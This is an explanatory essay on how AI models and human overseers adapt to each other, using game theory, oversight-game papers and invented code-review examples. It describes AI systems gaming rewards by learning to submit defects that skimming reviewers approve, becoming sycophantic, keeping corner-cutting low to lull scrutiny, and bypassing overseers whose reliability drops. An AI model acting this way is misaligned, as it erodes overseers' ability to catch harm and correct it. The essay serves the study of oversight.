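# Two-timescale dynamics between offline AI training and slower human overseer adaptation

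## How a trained AI and its human overseers adjust to each other

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential work commonly have people check the results. For example, a programmer reads an AI agent's code before it reaches customers, and a radiologist goes over a scan that a program has flagged. An overseer is a person who reviews, approves, corrects or stops an AI system's work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the job into monitoring, which means checking the system's behaviour against a standard, and intervening, which ranges from correcting a single output to retraining the whole system.

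Overseers learn from experience where the system tends to fail, and they check more or less closely as a result. The system changes too, because developers keep records of what overseers accepted and rejected and may train later versions on them. The two sides therefore adapt to each other, but rarely at the same pace. One model may stay in use for months while its overseers change their habits in a week. Elsewhere, developers release new versions several times a day, and overseers hardly change between one version and the next. This difference in pace can affect how the system and its overseers eventually behave, and therefore how much protection the checking gives.

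### Training, deployment and replacement

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, responds to input according to a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In offline training, the developer assembles a fixed set of data beforehand, and the model has no live interaction with anyone while it learns. The data come in batches because people use the current model for a while before the developer trains on the accumulated records. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), which describes the model that suggests edits in the Cursor code editor, states that most other providers train on static datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months.

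Coding agents are a partial exception, since developers train them largely in simulated programming environments, where the model acts and receives scores. But these simulations either leave out the overseer or imitate one only roughly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a paper on Cursor's coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues remark that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A model therefore still has to learn about real overseers largely from records of them.

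Some of those records are logged behaviour. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant unless they opted out. The data include the outputs users accepted or modified, the requests they typed and the surrounding code. GitHub excludes its business customers' data. Other records are explicit judgements, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or choices of the better of two answers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning, a type of training that makes highly scored behaviour more likely.

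After training and testing, the developer deploys the model, and its weights stay fixed while people use it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) attributes this to the need for training infrastructure, the risk of erasing earlier abilities, and the new round of evaluation and safety testing that each update requires. Eventually the developer replaces the model with one trained on newer data, which may include the record of how people handled the old model. The deployment cadence is how often this happens.

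Human feedback can change a model substantially in a single training update. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward when training an update to GPT‑4o. The new reward weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

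### What overseers change

Trust is the overseer's expectation of how often the system will be right on a given kind of task, and it changes with evidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged over many trials whether an AI's answer was correct and got immediate feedback on each judgment. They gradually revised both their baseline trust and the weight they gave to the AI's stated confidence. Logs don't record trust directly, so it affects the next training set only through what people do because of it.

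The most important of these is scrutiny, or how much effort the overseer puts into checking the AI's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that people overseeing a coding agent both review its code and approve actions, such as running a command or reading a password file, that may never show up in the code. Scrutiny affects the training set through the quality of the labels. In the log, an approval after twenty minutes of reading can look identical to one after a glance.

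The way developers correct an agent's faults affects the record available for later training. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers prompting the agent again, repairing the code by hand, or writing a lasting instruction for later tasks. A new prompt puts a complaint next to the faulty output, whereas a manual repair supplies an example of the right answer if the model's developer can see what happened to the code. A lasting instruction may prevent the fault from recurring, so that later logs contain fewer instances of it. People who stop correcting small faults leave a record of acceptance. They may stop because each fix creates more review work. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt obliged to re-read all of an agent's code after each fix, because the agent might have changed other things.

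### One loop across two releases

In an invented example, one reviewer checks the work of a coding agent. Release 1 of the agent submits 100 changes a month, 10 of which contain a defect. At first the reviewer reads every line and catches 8 of the 10. Most of the changes are sound, so the reviewer comes to trust the agent, and by the fourth month skims and catches only 3. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. Their approvals rose while their written comments fell, although the agents were also updated during this period, and better code would justify some of the change.

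If the reviewer approves all sound changes, a month of careful reading produces 92 approvals, 2 of them mistaken, and a month of skimming produces 97, 7 of them mistaken. The log records every approval as a success, including the mistaken ones. Skimming raises the chance of approving a defective change from 20% to 70%.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain Cursor's method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward exactly when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Suppose that all the defects are in one recognisable kind of change, such as hurried edits to code that the agent has not fully read. The careful reviewer accepts 20% of these edits, so their average reward is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05, and training teaches the model to hold them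 back. The skimming reviewer accepts 70% of them, so their average reward is 0.75 × 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.45, and training teaches the model to submit them.

The developer trains release 2 on data from the recent months, when overseers were skimming. Release 2 submits more of the hurried edits, and defects rise to 25 in every 100 changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar loop in which tired overseers approve quickly and retraining then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

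After the release, several defects reach customers, and within two weeks the reviewer is reading every line again. Release 2 was trained for a reviewer who skims, and it cannot adapt because its weights are fixed. The reviewer now rejects 20 of its 25 defective changes each month. Those rejections go into the log for release 3, which will learn to hold back the hurried edits, and the reviewer may well relax again. This example alone cannot show whether the AI and the reviewer will reach a stable state or keep cycling.

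### Which side is faster

At Cursor, the AI usually adapts faster than its overseers. Releasing a Tab model and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and a new version of Composer can appear as often as every five hours. Each cycle still trains on a batch of recorded data, but the data is very recent. A model updated this often can quickly learn to exploit a gap in the reward. Composer at one point learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write, and Jackson and colleagues had to change the reward to stop the editing rate from collapsing. People's habits can take months to change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of its coding agent Claude Code shift to fully automatic approval gradually, over hundreds of sessions. Successive versions of a model on a five-hour cycle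 are therefore overseen by people whose habits have barely changed.

When a new model is released only every few months, overseers adapt faster than the AI. They have time to discover the model's weak spots, adjust, and settle into a routine long before the next one arrives. Some human changes happen even faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which people's vigilance against dangerous commands declined within a single session.

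Both cases are more complicated because a developer normally pools the records of many overseers. One reviewer's change of habit therefore barely affects training, while a new release reaches all the reviewers at once. The AI is adjusting to something closer to the average behavior of a population, which can change more slowly than the behavior of any one person in it.

### An AI system has several clocks

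A model's behaviour can change between releases even though its weights stay fixed, which the discussion so far has ignored. An agent told to leave the test files alone can comply in its next step, seconds later, because the instruction is now part of the text it works from. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) calls the weights "slow" and such text "fast", and trains the two together. In its experiments, training both matched the best accuracy of weight training alone in as little as a third of the steps, and left the weights closer to their starting values. This suggests that the two timescales interact, because the weights don't have to learn what the text already captures.

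An AI system may have a memory that carries notes from one session to another, which lets its behavior change between releases. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a memory, had Mistral Large repeat 97 simulated banking tasks and store a lesson after each attempt. When it had corrections to learn from, its success rate rose to 2.6 times the rate without memory, with no change to its weights. The corrections were the benchmark's verified solutions, which are more reliable than anything a busy overseer is likely to write. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping recent facts and preferences in memory and using only stable patterns for weight updates, which should be less frequent and well tested.

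An AI can thus adapt both faster and more slowly than its overseer. The agent that obeys the instruction about test files adapts before the reviewer has formed any habit. But its tendency to edit test files remains in the weights and will return in any session that lacks the instruction, until a release months later removes it. Calling the AI "the fast side" therefore means little without specifying which kind of adaptation is meant. People also change at several speeds. Their attention fades within an hour, while trust builds over weeks. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from a slower, systemic kind, in which developers watch results over many tasks and may decide to retrain.

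Few studies follow both an AI and its human overseers long enough to see them adjust to each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found 7 in which the human and the AI adapted to each other, and 11 that observed more than one episode of interaction.

### Treating the pair as a game

In mathematics, a game is any situation in which each side's result depends on what both sides choose. The sides don't have to be rivals, and the model doesn't need intentions. Each side only needs a number that its adjustments tend to reduce. For a model, that number is the error or missed reward in training, and for the reviewer it might be the time spent reviewing.

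Suppose that careful reading takes 20 minutes per change, skimming takes 5, and each missed defect takes 180 minutes to repair. Careful reading misses 20% of defects and skimming misses 70%, as before. With release 1, where one change in ten is defective, careful reading takes an average of 20 + 180 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 23.6 minutes per change, including repairs, and skimming takes 5 + 180 × 0.7 × 0.10 = 17.6. Skimming is therefore the reviewer's best response to release 1, meaning the choice that is best for one side when the other side's choice is held fixed. With release 2, where a quarter of the changes are defective, careful reading takes 29 minutes and skimming takes 36.5, so careful reading is the best response. Careful reading becomes the better choice when the defect rate rises above one in six. On these numbers, the reviewer's drift toward skimming under release 1 was a sensible response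 to the low defect rate, although it spoiled the training data for release 2.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes repeated retraining as a sequence in which each new model is the best one for the data produced by deploying the previous model. Each model is therefore a best response to people as they were when that data was recorded.

Timescale separation means that one learner updates so much faster than the other that it nearly settles between the other's changes. If a reviewer needs two weeks to adjust to a release that lasts six months, the reviewer spends more than nine-tenths of that time in a settled routine, and most of the next training set reflects that routine. If a new version arrives every five hours, about 67 arrive in the two weeks the reviewer needs to adjust.

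If a trained AI and its overseers settle into a stable pattern, it may be a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is a best response to the other's. It may instead be a leader-follower equilibrium, in which one side chooses while anticipating the other's reaction and the other side only responds. Which one they reach can affect how carefully people check the AI's work, and a statement such as "a person reviews every change" is true whether the reviewer reads carefully or skims. An organisation that keeps scrutiny high, knowing that training will adapt to it, could get better work from the next model than one that lets each reviewer respond to the current model. A developer who anticipates the reviewers' reaction when choosing a model could also steer them towards checking less. The faster side does not necessarily lead, because a learner can update quickly without anticipating the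 other side's reaction, or anticipate it while updating slowly.

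## Nash and leader-follower outcomes in a simple oversight game

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give formal definitions of the Nash and leader-follower equilibria for two players who each try to keep a cost low. Call their choices x₁ and x₂ and their costs f₁ and f₂, each of which depends on both choices. The pair (x₁\*, x₂\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

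f₁(x₁\*, x₂\*) ≤ f₁(x₁, x₂\*) for every x₁, and f₂(x₁\*, x₂\*) ≤ f₂(x₁\*, x₂) for every x₂.

In words, neither player can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice.

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, player 1 leads and player 2 best-responds to the leader's choice. If the follower always has exactly one best response, r(x₁), the leader's equilibrium choice is the x₁ that minimises f₁(x₁, r(x₁)). If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader by definition plans for the one that is worst for the leader.

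The two equilibria also differ in which gradients are zero. A player's partial gradient measures how a small change in their own choice affects their own cost when the other player's behaviour is held fixed. The leader's total gradient adds the effect of the follower's reaction, which is the slope of f₁ in x₂ multiplied by the slope of r. At a Nash equilibrium away from the edges of the range, both players' partial gradients are zero. At a leader-follower equilibrium, the follower's partial gradient and the leader's total gradient are zero.

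### Scrutiny against corner-cutting

The following game is an invented illustration. The human picks a level of scrutiny s and the AI picks a level of corner-cutting a, both between 0 and 1. The costs are

human: s²/2 + a(1 − s)

AI: a²/2 − a(1 − s)

The term a(1 − s) is undetected harm, the corner-cutting that gets past the overseer. The human bears that harm plus the effort of checking, s²/2, which rises faster as checking increases. For the AI, undetected corner-cutting is a gain, because work that passes review counts as a success in training. The term a²/2 is the AI's penalty for corner-cutting regardless of the overseer, such as from failed automated tests. A negative total is a net gain.

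The human's partial gradient is s − a, so the human's best response is s = a, which means checking as much as the AI cuts corners. The AI's partial gradient is a − (1 − s), so its best response is a = 1 − s, which means cutting corners to the extent that the human isn't checking. At a Nash equilibrium both conditions hold, so s = 1 − s and s = a = 1/2.

If the human leads, the AI responds with a = 1 − s. Substituting this into the human's cost gives s²/2 + (1 − s)², whose slope is 3s − 2, so the human chooses s = 2/3 and the AI responds with a = 1/3. If the AI leads, the human responds with s = a. The AI's cost becomes a²/2 − a(1 − a), whose slope is 3a − 1, so the AI chooses a = 1/3 and the human responds with s = 1/3.

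| Outcome | Scrutiny | Corner-cutting | Human's cost | AI's cost | Undetected harm | Checking effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Human-led | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | −0.056 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| AI-led | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.278 | −0.167 | 0.222 | 0.056 |

As expected, each side does better leading than at the Nash equilibrium, since a leader could always pick its Nash choice and get the Nash outcome. Surprisingly, the human does even better by following. Both sides do best when the AI leads, but undetected harm is lowest when the human leads.

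More scrutiny makes the AI cut fewer corners, so a human who leads checks more than at the Nash equilibrium, which hurts the AI. The human also checks more when the AI cuts more corners, so an AI that leads cuts fewer than at the equilibrium to keep scrutiny low, which helps the human. Corner-cutting is 1/3 whichever side leads, but heavy checking holds it there only when the human leads. When the AI leads, it limits its own corner-cutting, and the human spends a quarter as much effort on checking but lets twice as much harm through.

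Which outcome is better therefore depends on whether one counts only harm or also the overseer's effort. The human's cost function weights harm and effort equally. Someone who weighted harm more than one and a half times as heavily as effort would prefer the human-led outcome. That could easily be the right weight for a security flaw that harms customers rather than the reviewer, but the extra reading would be hard to justify for a badly named variable.

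These rankings mostly hold under moderate changes to the chosen numbers. If checking takes twice or half as much effort, both sides still have their lowest cost under AI leadership, and harm is still lowest under human leadership. The Nash outcome's rank is less stable. When checking takes half the effort, undetected harm is 0.111 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.120 when the AI leads, so an AI that anticipates its overseer can do slightly more damage than one that does not. Other cost functions could change the rankings further, and nobody has measured which ones describe real overseers.

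### Keeping to a commitment

A leader has to pass up an immediate gain. In the human-led outcome, the AI cuts corners at 1/3, and the human's best response is to reduce scrutiny from 2/3 to 1/3. This would lower the human's cost from 0.333 to 0.278 if the AI stayed at 1/3. But an AI that follows would respond to the lower scrutiny with a = 2/3, raising the human's cost to 0.5. Similarly, when the AI leads and scrutiny is 1/3, it could double its corner-cutting and lower its cost from −0.167 to −0.222 until the overseer noticed. Whether ordinary learning leads either side to pass up these gains depends on the learning process, which the equilibrium definitions don't specify.

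Economists have long studied this problem in inspection games, where an inspector decides whether to spend resources on a check and the other party decides whether to break a rule. If neither can commit, both sides usually randomise in equilibrium, and each side's rate must leave the other indifferent between its two options. In the earlier code review example, the reviewer does equally well by reading carefully or skimming when one change in six is defective. The defect rate would therefore have to be one in six in any equilibrium where the reviewer randomises, however heavily training penalised the AI for getting caught. A heavier penalty would only let the reviewer read carefully less often.

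*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI that solves problems and an auditor that checks its work. A larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium probability of an audit, while the probability of aligned behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In laboratory experiments with people, higher punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. The paper takes this as a reason to evaluate the behaviour that learning produces instead of relying on the equilibrium formula.

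An overseer who can commit to a checking rate is not bound by the indifference condition. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes modelling oversight as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a pattern of checks and an attacker responds to it. This suits an organisation that can set and enforce an audit schedule better than it suits a lone reviewer, because nothing stops the reviewer from skimming when busy. One remedy from the economics literature, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also describes, is to give the monitoring to a separate supervisor with their own rewards. This can restore commitment, but it also gives the supervisor and the supervised an opportunity to collude.

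### The off-switch game: the robot moves first

Published models of oversight make quite different assumptions about timing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to benefit the person but is uncertain about U.

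Suppose, for illustration, that the robot assigns a 60% chance to U = 10 and a 40% chance to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person blocks the action whenever it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

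The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the person in the example chose wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes, waiting would be worth 6 − 10e, and the robot would do better by acting at once if e exceeded 40%. The paper uses a more realistic error model, in which mistakes are more likely when less is at stake, and finds a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. In its example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

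The robot is the leader in the off-switch game because it chooses while anticipating how the person will respond. Its leadership is harmless because both sides share one objective, whereas in the scrutiny game the AI gains from the harm that the human misses. The off-switch game also treats the person's reliability as constant. If an overseer checks less carefully after months of good proposals, e rises, and a robot that once did better by waiting could come to do better by bypassing them.

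### The Oversight Game: both sides choose at once

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch problem to many steps and make the choices simultaneous. At each step, a fixed pretrained model proposes an action. The AI then chooses between "play" (go ahead) and "ask" (defer to the human), while the human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". A correction or shutdown is possible only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati justify the simultaneous timing by arguing that people cannot watch every decision as it happens, and that an agent that always waited for permission would be of little use for automation.

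Overman and Bayati's main guarantee is that, under two conditions, more autonomy that benefits the AI never harms the human. The first condition is that the game is a potential game, which means that whenever one player changes its own policy, the change in that player's value equals the change in a single shared function, the potential. If the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the potential therefore rises by the same amount. The human's value equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. The second condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that this term does not fall when the AI asks less. The human's value then cannot fall either.

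The guarantee therefore depends on whether real oversight is a potential game, and the scrutiny game is not one. In a potential game with smooth costs, if more activity by the AI raises the human's incentive to act, then more activity by the human must raise the AI's incentive by the same amount. In the scrutiny game the two effects have opposite signs, because corner-cutting encourages scrutiny and scrutiny discourages corner-cutting. Overman and Bayati treat the condition as a specification for the interface designer to meet, and do not claim that it holds naturally. They also show that the guarantee weakens gradually when the two sides' rewards differ by a bounded amount.

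The simplest way to meet the specification is to give both sides the same reward. Their reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If safe policies exist, one of them uses the least oversight, and neither side can improve on it by any change that keeps behaviour safe. The restriction to safe changes matters. In their first test, the penalty is 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. In a single step where the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, the reward is −0.2 if the AI asks and the human oversees, and −50 if the AI plays and the human trusts. Yet neither side can improve the second outcome alone, because asking a human who trusts gives −50.1, and so does overseeing an AI that plays. Both pairs are therefore Nash equilibria, even though the second allows the unsafe action.

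If either side could move first and the other could see the move, the bad equilibrium would disappear. An AI moving first would ask, and the human would see the request and oversee. With simultaneous moves, the outcome depends on where learning starts. With these payoffs, only a narrow range of starting points leads to the bad equilibrium, because the AI does better by asking whenever the chance that the human will oversee is above 1 in 500. The range would be wider for an overseer who had almost stopped looking.

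The first test placed lava, which the model had never encountered in training, in its usual path through a grid. Both policies began by intervening at about half of the steps, so they started far from the trap. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and both intervention rates settled at 28.2%. This worked even though the human's corrections were random choices among actions that avoided immediate danger.

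The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email, payments or a smart lock, following instructions that leave out something important. Overman and Bayati fine-tuned two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to choose between play and ask and the other to choose between trust and oversee. Over 10 runs, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky points and the overseer oversaw at 99.8%. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% for the AI and 2.7% for the overseer.

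These coordination rates are impressive, but the "human" was also a language model. It received the same reward as the AI and learned in parallel by the same method. The experiment therefore shows that two similar learners can find the good equilibrium when their interests coincide. It does not test a human overseer who adapts at a different pace from the AI or grows tired of checking.

### When each side knows something the other does not

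In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) keeps the same four choices and the shared reward but adds private information. The human knows how much each result is worth, and the AI knows whether its proposal is sound. The game is a contextual bandit, a repeated decision problem in which one round's action does not change the situation in the next. This simplification makes it possible to solve a single round exactly.

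In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator on average if the shelf is sound, and −840 if a bracket is giving way. The robot can tell which is true from its sensors, but the operator can't and believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Going ahead therefore looks worthwhile to the operator, with an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Asking carries a penalty of 100.

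Suppose first that the operator treats a request as uninformative. The operator would stop the robot only if the prior chance of a hazard exceeded about 34%, so at 30% the operator trusts it. The robot gains nothing by asking, because no correction would follow, and the hazardous retrieval goes ahead. Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard. The operator then infers from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, and stops it. The robot puts the chance that this operator minds a toppled stack at 50%, but the second arrangement is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more per round than always going ahead.

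The order of moves is the same in both cases, with the operator deciding whether to oversee before seeing whether the robot has asked. Overseeing takes effect only if the robot asks, so an operator who knows the robot's rule can decide in advance to stop whatever it asks about. The outcome depends on whether the operator's choice takes account of that rule. This is good evidence, though only from a model, that timing alone does not determine who adapts to whom.

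Over repeated rounds, even the operator who ignores requests in the moment can learn. The operator can learn from accidents, because each hazardous retrieval has a 90% chance of dropping something, which never happens with a sound shelf. The robot can also teach the operator by asking even though the operator will trust this time. In Tong's model, the operator responds one round late, so the robot loses 100 and the hazardous retrieval still goes ahead once, but from the next round the operator knows what a request means. Asking is better than never asking if the chance that the operator cares about the hazard exceeds 12% divided by the discount factor (the weight of the next round relative to the present one). The lag therefore makes honest signalling somewhat harder to justify, though not by much when the next round counts almost as much as this one. Tong does not compare asking with learning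 from accidents.

### Drawing who can adapt to whom

The order of moves can mislead, so a notation that shows adaptation directly is useful. A multi-agent influence diagram draws a game as a network, with squares for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the player knows when deciding. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a node for each decision, representing the rule by which the player decides. An arrow from one player's rule to another's means that the second player's best rule depends on the first's. In the scrutiny game, arrows run both ways between the overseer's rule and the AI's. The Nash equilibria are the outcomes in which each rule is a best response to the other.

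The notation distinguishes two ways of changing a player's behaviour from outside. A pre-policy intervention happens before the players settle on their rules, so the others can adapt to it, while a post-policy intervention happens afterwards, when their rules are fixed. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who may go to university and a firm that sees only whether the worker went. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The two types are equally likely.

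If someone forces the worker to attend and the firm does not know, the firm keeps its old hiring rule, and the worker averages 3.5 or −1.5, depending on the original equilibrium. If a public lottery decides who attends, the firm learns that a degree no longer indicates temperament, so it offers everyone a job and the worker averages 4.25. Hammond and colleagues stress that the two kinds of intervention differ because of what the players know when they decide, not because of the order of play.

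Whether the AI can adapt also determines whether an overseer benefits from checking more. Consider an overseer who raises scrutiny from 1/2, its level at the Nash equilibrium of the scrutiny game, to 2/3. If the AI cannot adapt, corner-cutting stays at 1/2 and the human's cost rises from 0.375 to 0.389, because the extra checking adds more cost than it saves by catching harm. If the AI can adapt, corner-cutting falls to 1/3 and the human's cost falls to 0.333. An organisation that tried stricter review for a month with one fixed model would see only the rise in cost and might reasonably conclude that stricter review was a waste of time.

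Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, use this notation to model a leader's commitment as an intervention. The intervention fixes the leader's rule and removes the arrows into it, but keeps the arrow to the follower's rule. If the overseer leads in the scrutiny game, the only arrow left between the two rules therefore runs from the overseer's to the AI's, and it runs the other way if the AI leads.

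Mishra and colleagues also allow an intervention to be visible to some players and hidden from others. In their example, the leader gets 2 at the only Nash equilibrium but 3 by openly committing to an otherwise inferior option, because the follower then changes its response. Openly committing to a coin flip between the leader's two options yields 3.5, which is one reason random audits can be attractive. A hidden commitment does not help the leader, because the follower responds as before. The paper gives the leader's payoff in that case as 2, but by its payoff table, a hidden commitment to the inferior option yields only 1.

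If a developer discards a strict overseer's rejections, or trains on records from before the overseer became strict, the training data don't show the model the overseer's commitment to strictness. The overseer then bears the burden of committing first, but the model does not adapt to that commitment.

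## Why the faster learner ends up following the slower one

In the leader-follower equilibria of the scrutiny game, the follower best-responds immediately and without error. Real overseers and training runs adjust step by step, on noisy evidence, while the other side is also changing. The mathematics of two-timescale stochastic approximation describes such a pair when one side adjusts much faster than the other. Its main result is that the faster learner stays close to the response it would settle on if the slower one stopped changing. In that sense the faster learner follows the slower one, although the slower one doesn't necessarily gain a leader's advantage.

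### Two noisy updates

Stochastic approximation is a way of solving an equation by taking repeated small steps when only noisy measurements are available. With a slow learner x₁ and a fast learner x₂, the updates at step n are

x₁ ← x₁ + αₙ (g₁(x₁, x₂) + noise)

x₂ ← x₂ + βₙ (g₂(x₁, x₂) + noise)

The functions g₁ and g₂ give the direction in which each side would move without noise. For a learner using gradient descent, this is the negative gradient of its loss. The step sizes αₙ and βₙ shrink as n grows. Their sums must be infinite, so that the learners can move as far as they need to, but the sums of their squares must be finite, so that the noise averages out. The ratio αₙ/βₙ must also tend to zero. For example, αₙ = 1/n and βₙ = 1/n^(2/3) meet these conditions. The slow learner's step size is then a tenth of the fast learner's at step 1,000 and a hundredth at step 1,000,000.

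*Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) analyses these updates by comparing them with differential equations. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) credits that paper with introducing the method. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) restates the argument before extending it.

The slow learner's x₁ hardly changes while the fast learner's x₂ settles. If x₂ has a single stable resting value λ(x₁) for a given x₁, it ends up close to that value and stays close as x₁ slowly changes. We can therefore replace x₂ with λ(x₁) in the slow learner's update, which leaves an equation in x₁ alone. If that equation has a single stable resting point x₁\*, the pair (x₁, x₂) converges to (x₁\*, λ(x₁\*)) with probability one.

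When the fast learner descends its own partial gradient and its cost has a single minimum, λ is its best-response curve. The pair first moves onto this curve and then along it. Programmers often use this by making the fast part a subroutine of the slow one. For instance, in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) tune language models on human preferences with a fast follower that tracks and corrects a bias in the estimates.

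The result requires that the directions g₁ and g₂ not change too abruptly, that the noise average zero, and that the learners' choices stay within bounds. Borkar assumes the last of these, while Vidyasagar proves it from stronger assumptions about stability. The fast learner must also have exactly one stable resting value for every choice the slow learner might make, which is the condition most likely to fail in practice.

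### The scrutiny game at different speeds

Without noise, and with very small steps, the learning process becomes a pair of differential equations. Let η be the speed at which the human adjusts scrutiny and γ the speed at which the AI adjusts corner-cutting. If each side descends its own partial gradient, then

s′ = η(a − s)

a′ = γ(1 − s − a)

where s′ and a′ are rates of change. Both are zero only when s = a = 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium. The speeds multiply the brackets without affecting where they equal zero, so the resting point is the same even if the AI is a thousand times faster than the human.

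The speeds do affect the path. Departures from the resting point change over time as e^(λt), where λ is now a number that solves

λ² + (η + γ)λ + 2ηγ = 0.

Both solutions have negative real parts, so the pair always converges. The path spirals if the solutions are complex, which happens when (η + γ)² < 8ηγ, meaning the faster side is less than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as fast as the slower one. Above that ratio, the pair settles without spiralling. Below it, the spiral is still hard to see. At equal speeds, the pair is only about 4% of its original distance from equilibrium after half a turn.

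Suppose scrutiny (s) and corner-cutting (a) both start at 0.2. If the AI adapts much faster than the human, corner-cutting jumps to 0.8 before scrutiny has changed much, then falls to 0.5 as scrutiny slowly rises. If the human adapts much faster, scrutiny is already at its best response to corner-cutting, and the two rise together to 0.5. Undetected harm, a(1 − s), ends at 0.25 in both cases, but early on it is 0.64 if the AI is faster and 0.16 if the human is.

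Once a fast AI has settled, undetected harm is (1 − s)², which is close to 1 if the human has almost stopped checking. Once a fast human has settled, undetected harm is a(1 − a), which never exceeds 0.25. A fast overseer therefore limits harm on the way to equilibrium, though speed doesn't change the harm at equilibrium.

Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, studies learners that descend their own partial gradients with constant but unequal step sizes. If the step sizes meet a stability condition, the learners converge to a stable Nash equilibrium from any nearby starting point. Unequal speeds change the path the learners take and which starting points lead to a given equilibrium. In a game with two Nash equilibria, such as the single-step Oversight Game with its safe and unsafe outcomes, relative speed could therefore help determine which one the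 learners reach.

Being the slower learner isn't always better, although Chasnov also tentatively suggests that it is, because the bend in the path tends to lower the slower player's cost. In the scrutiny game starting at s = a = 0.2, the human's cost just after the fast side settles is 0.66 if the human is the slower learner and 0.18 if the AI is.

### When the faster side has two settled responses

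In the scrutiny game, each additional bit of checking takes more effort than the last. The opposite may be true of code review, where much of the effort goes into understanding a change, and checking one more detail then takes little. Suppose the human's effort is 0.75s − 0.25s² instead of s²/2. Full scrutiny still takes 0.5 units of effort, but the first bit of checking now takes the most. Both partial gradients are still zero at s = a = 1/2.

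When corner-cutting is between 1/4 and 3/4, a human who adjusts in small steps now has two stable responses, no scrutiny and full scrutiny. The human moves all the way from no scrutiny to full scrutiny only when corner-cutting rises above 3/4, and all the way back only when it falls below 1/4.

If the human learns much faster than the AI, the two cycle forever. Corner-cutting rises slowly while the human isn't checking, until the human suddenly starts to check everything. Corner-cutting then falls slowly until the human stops checking. A code reviewer who skims one release and reads the next line by line shows much the same pattern.

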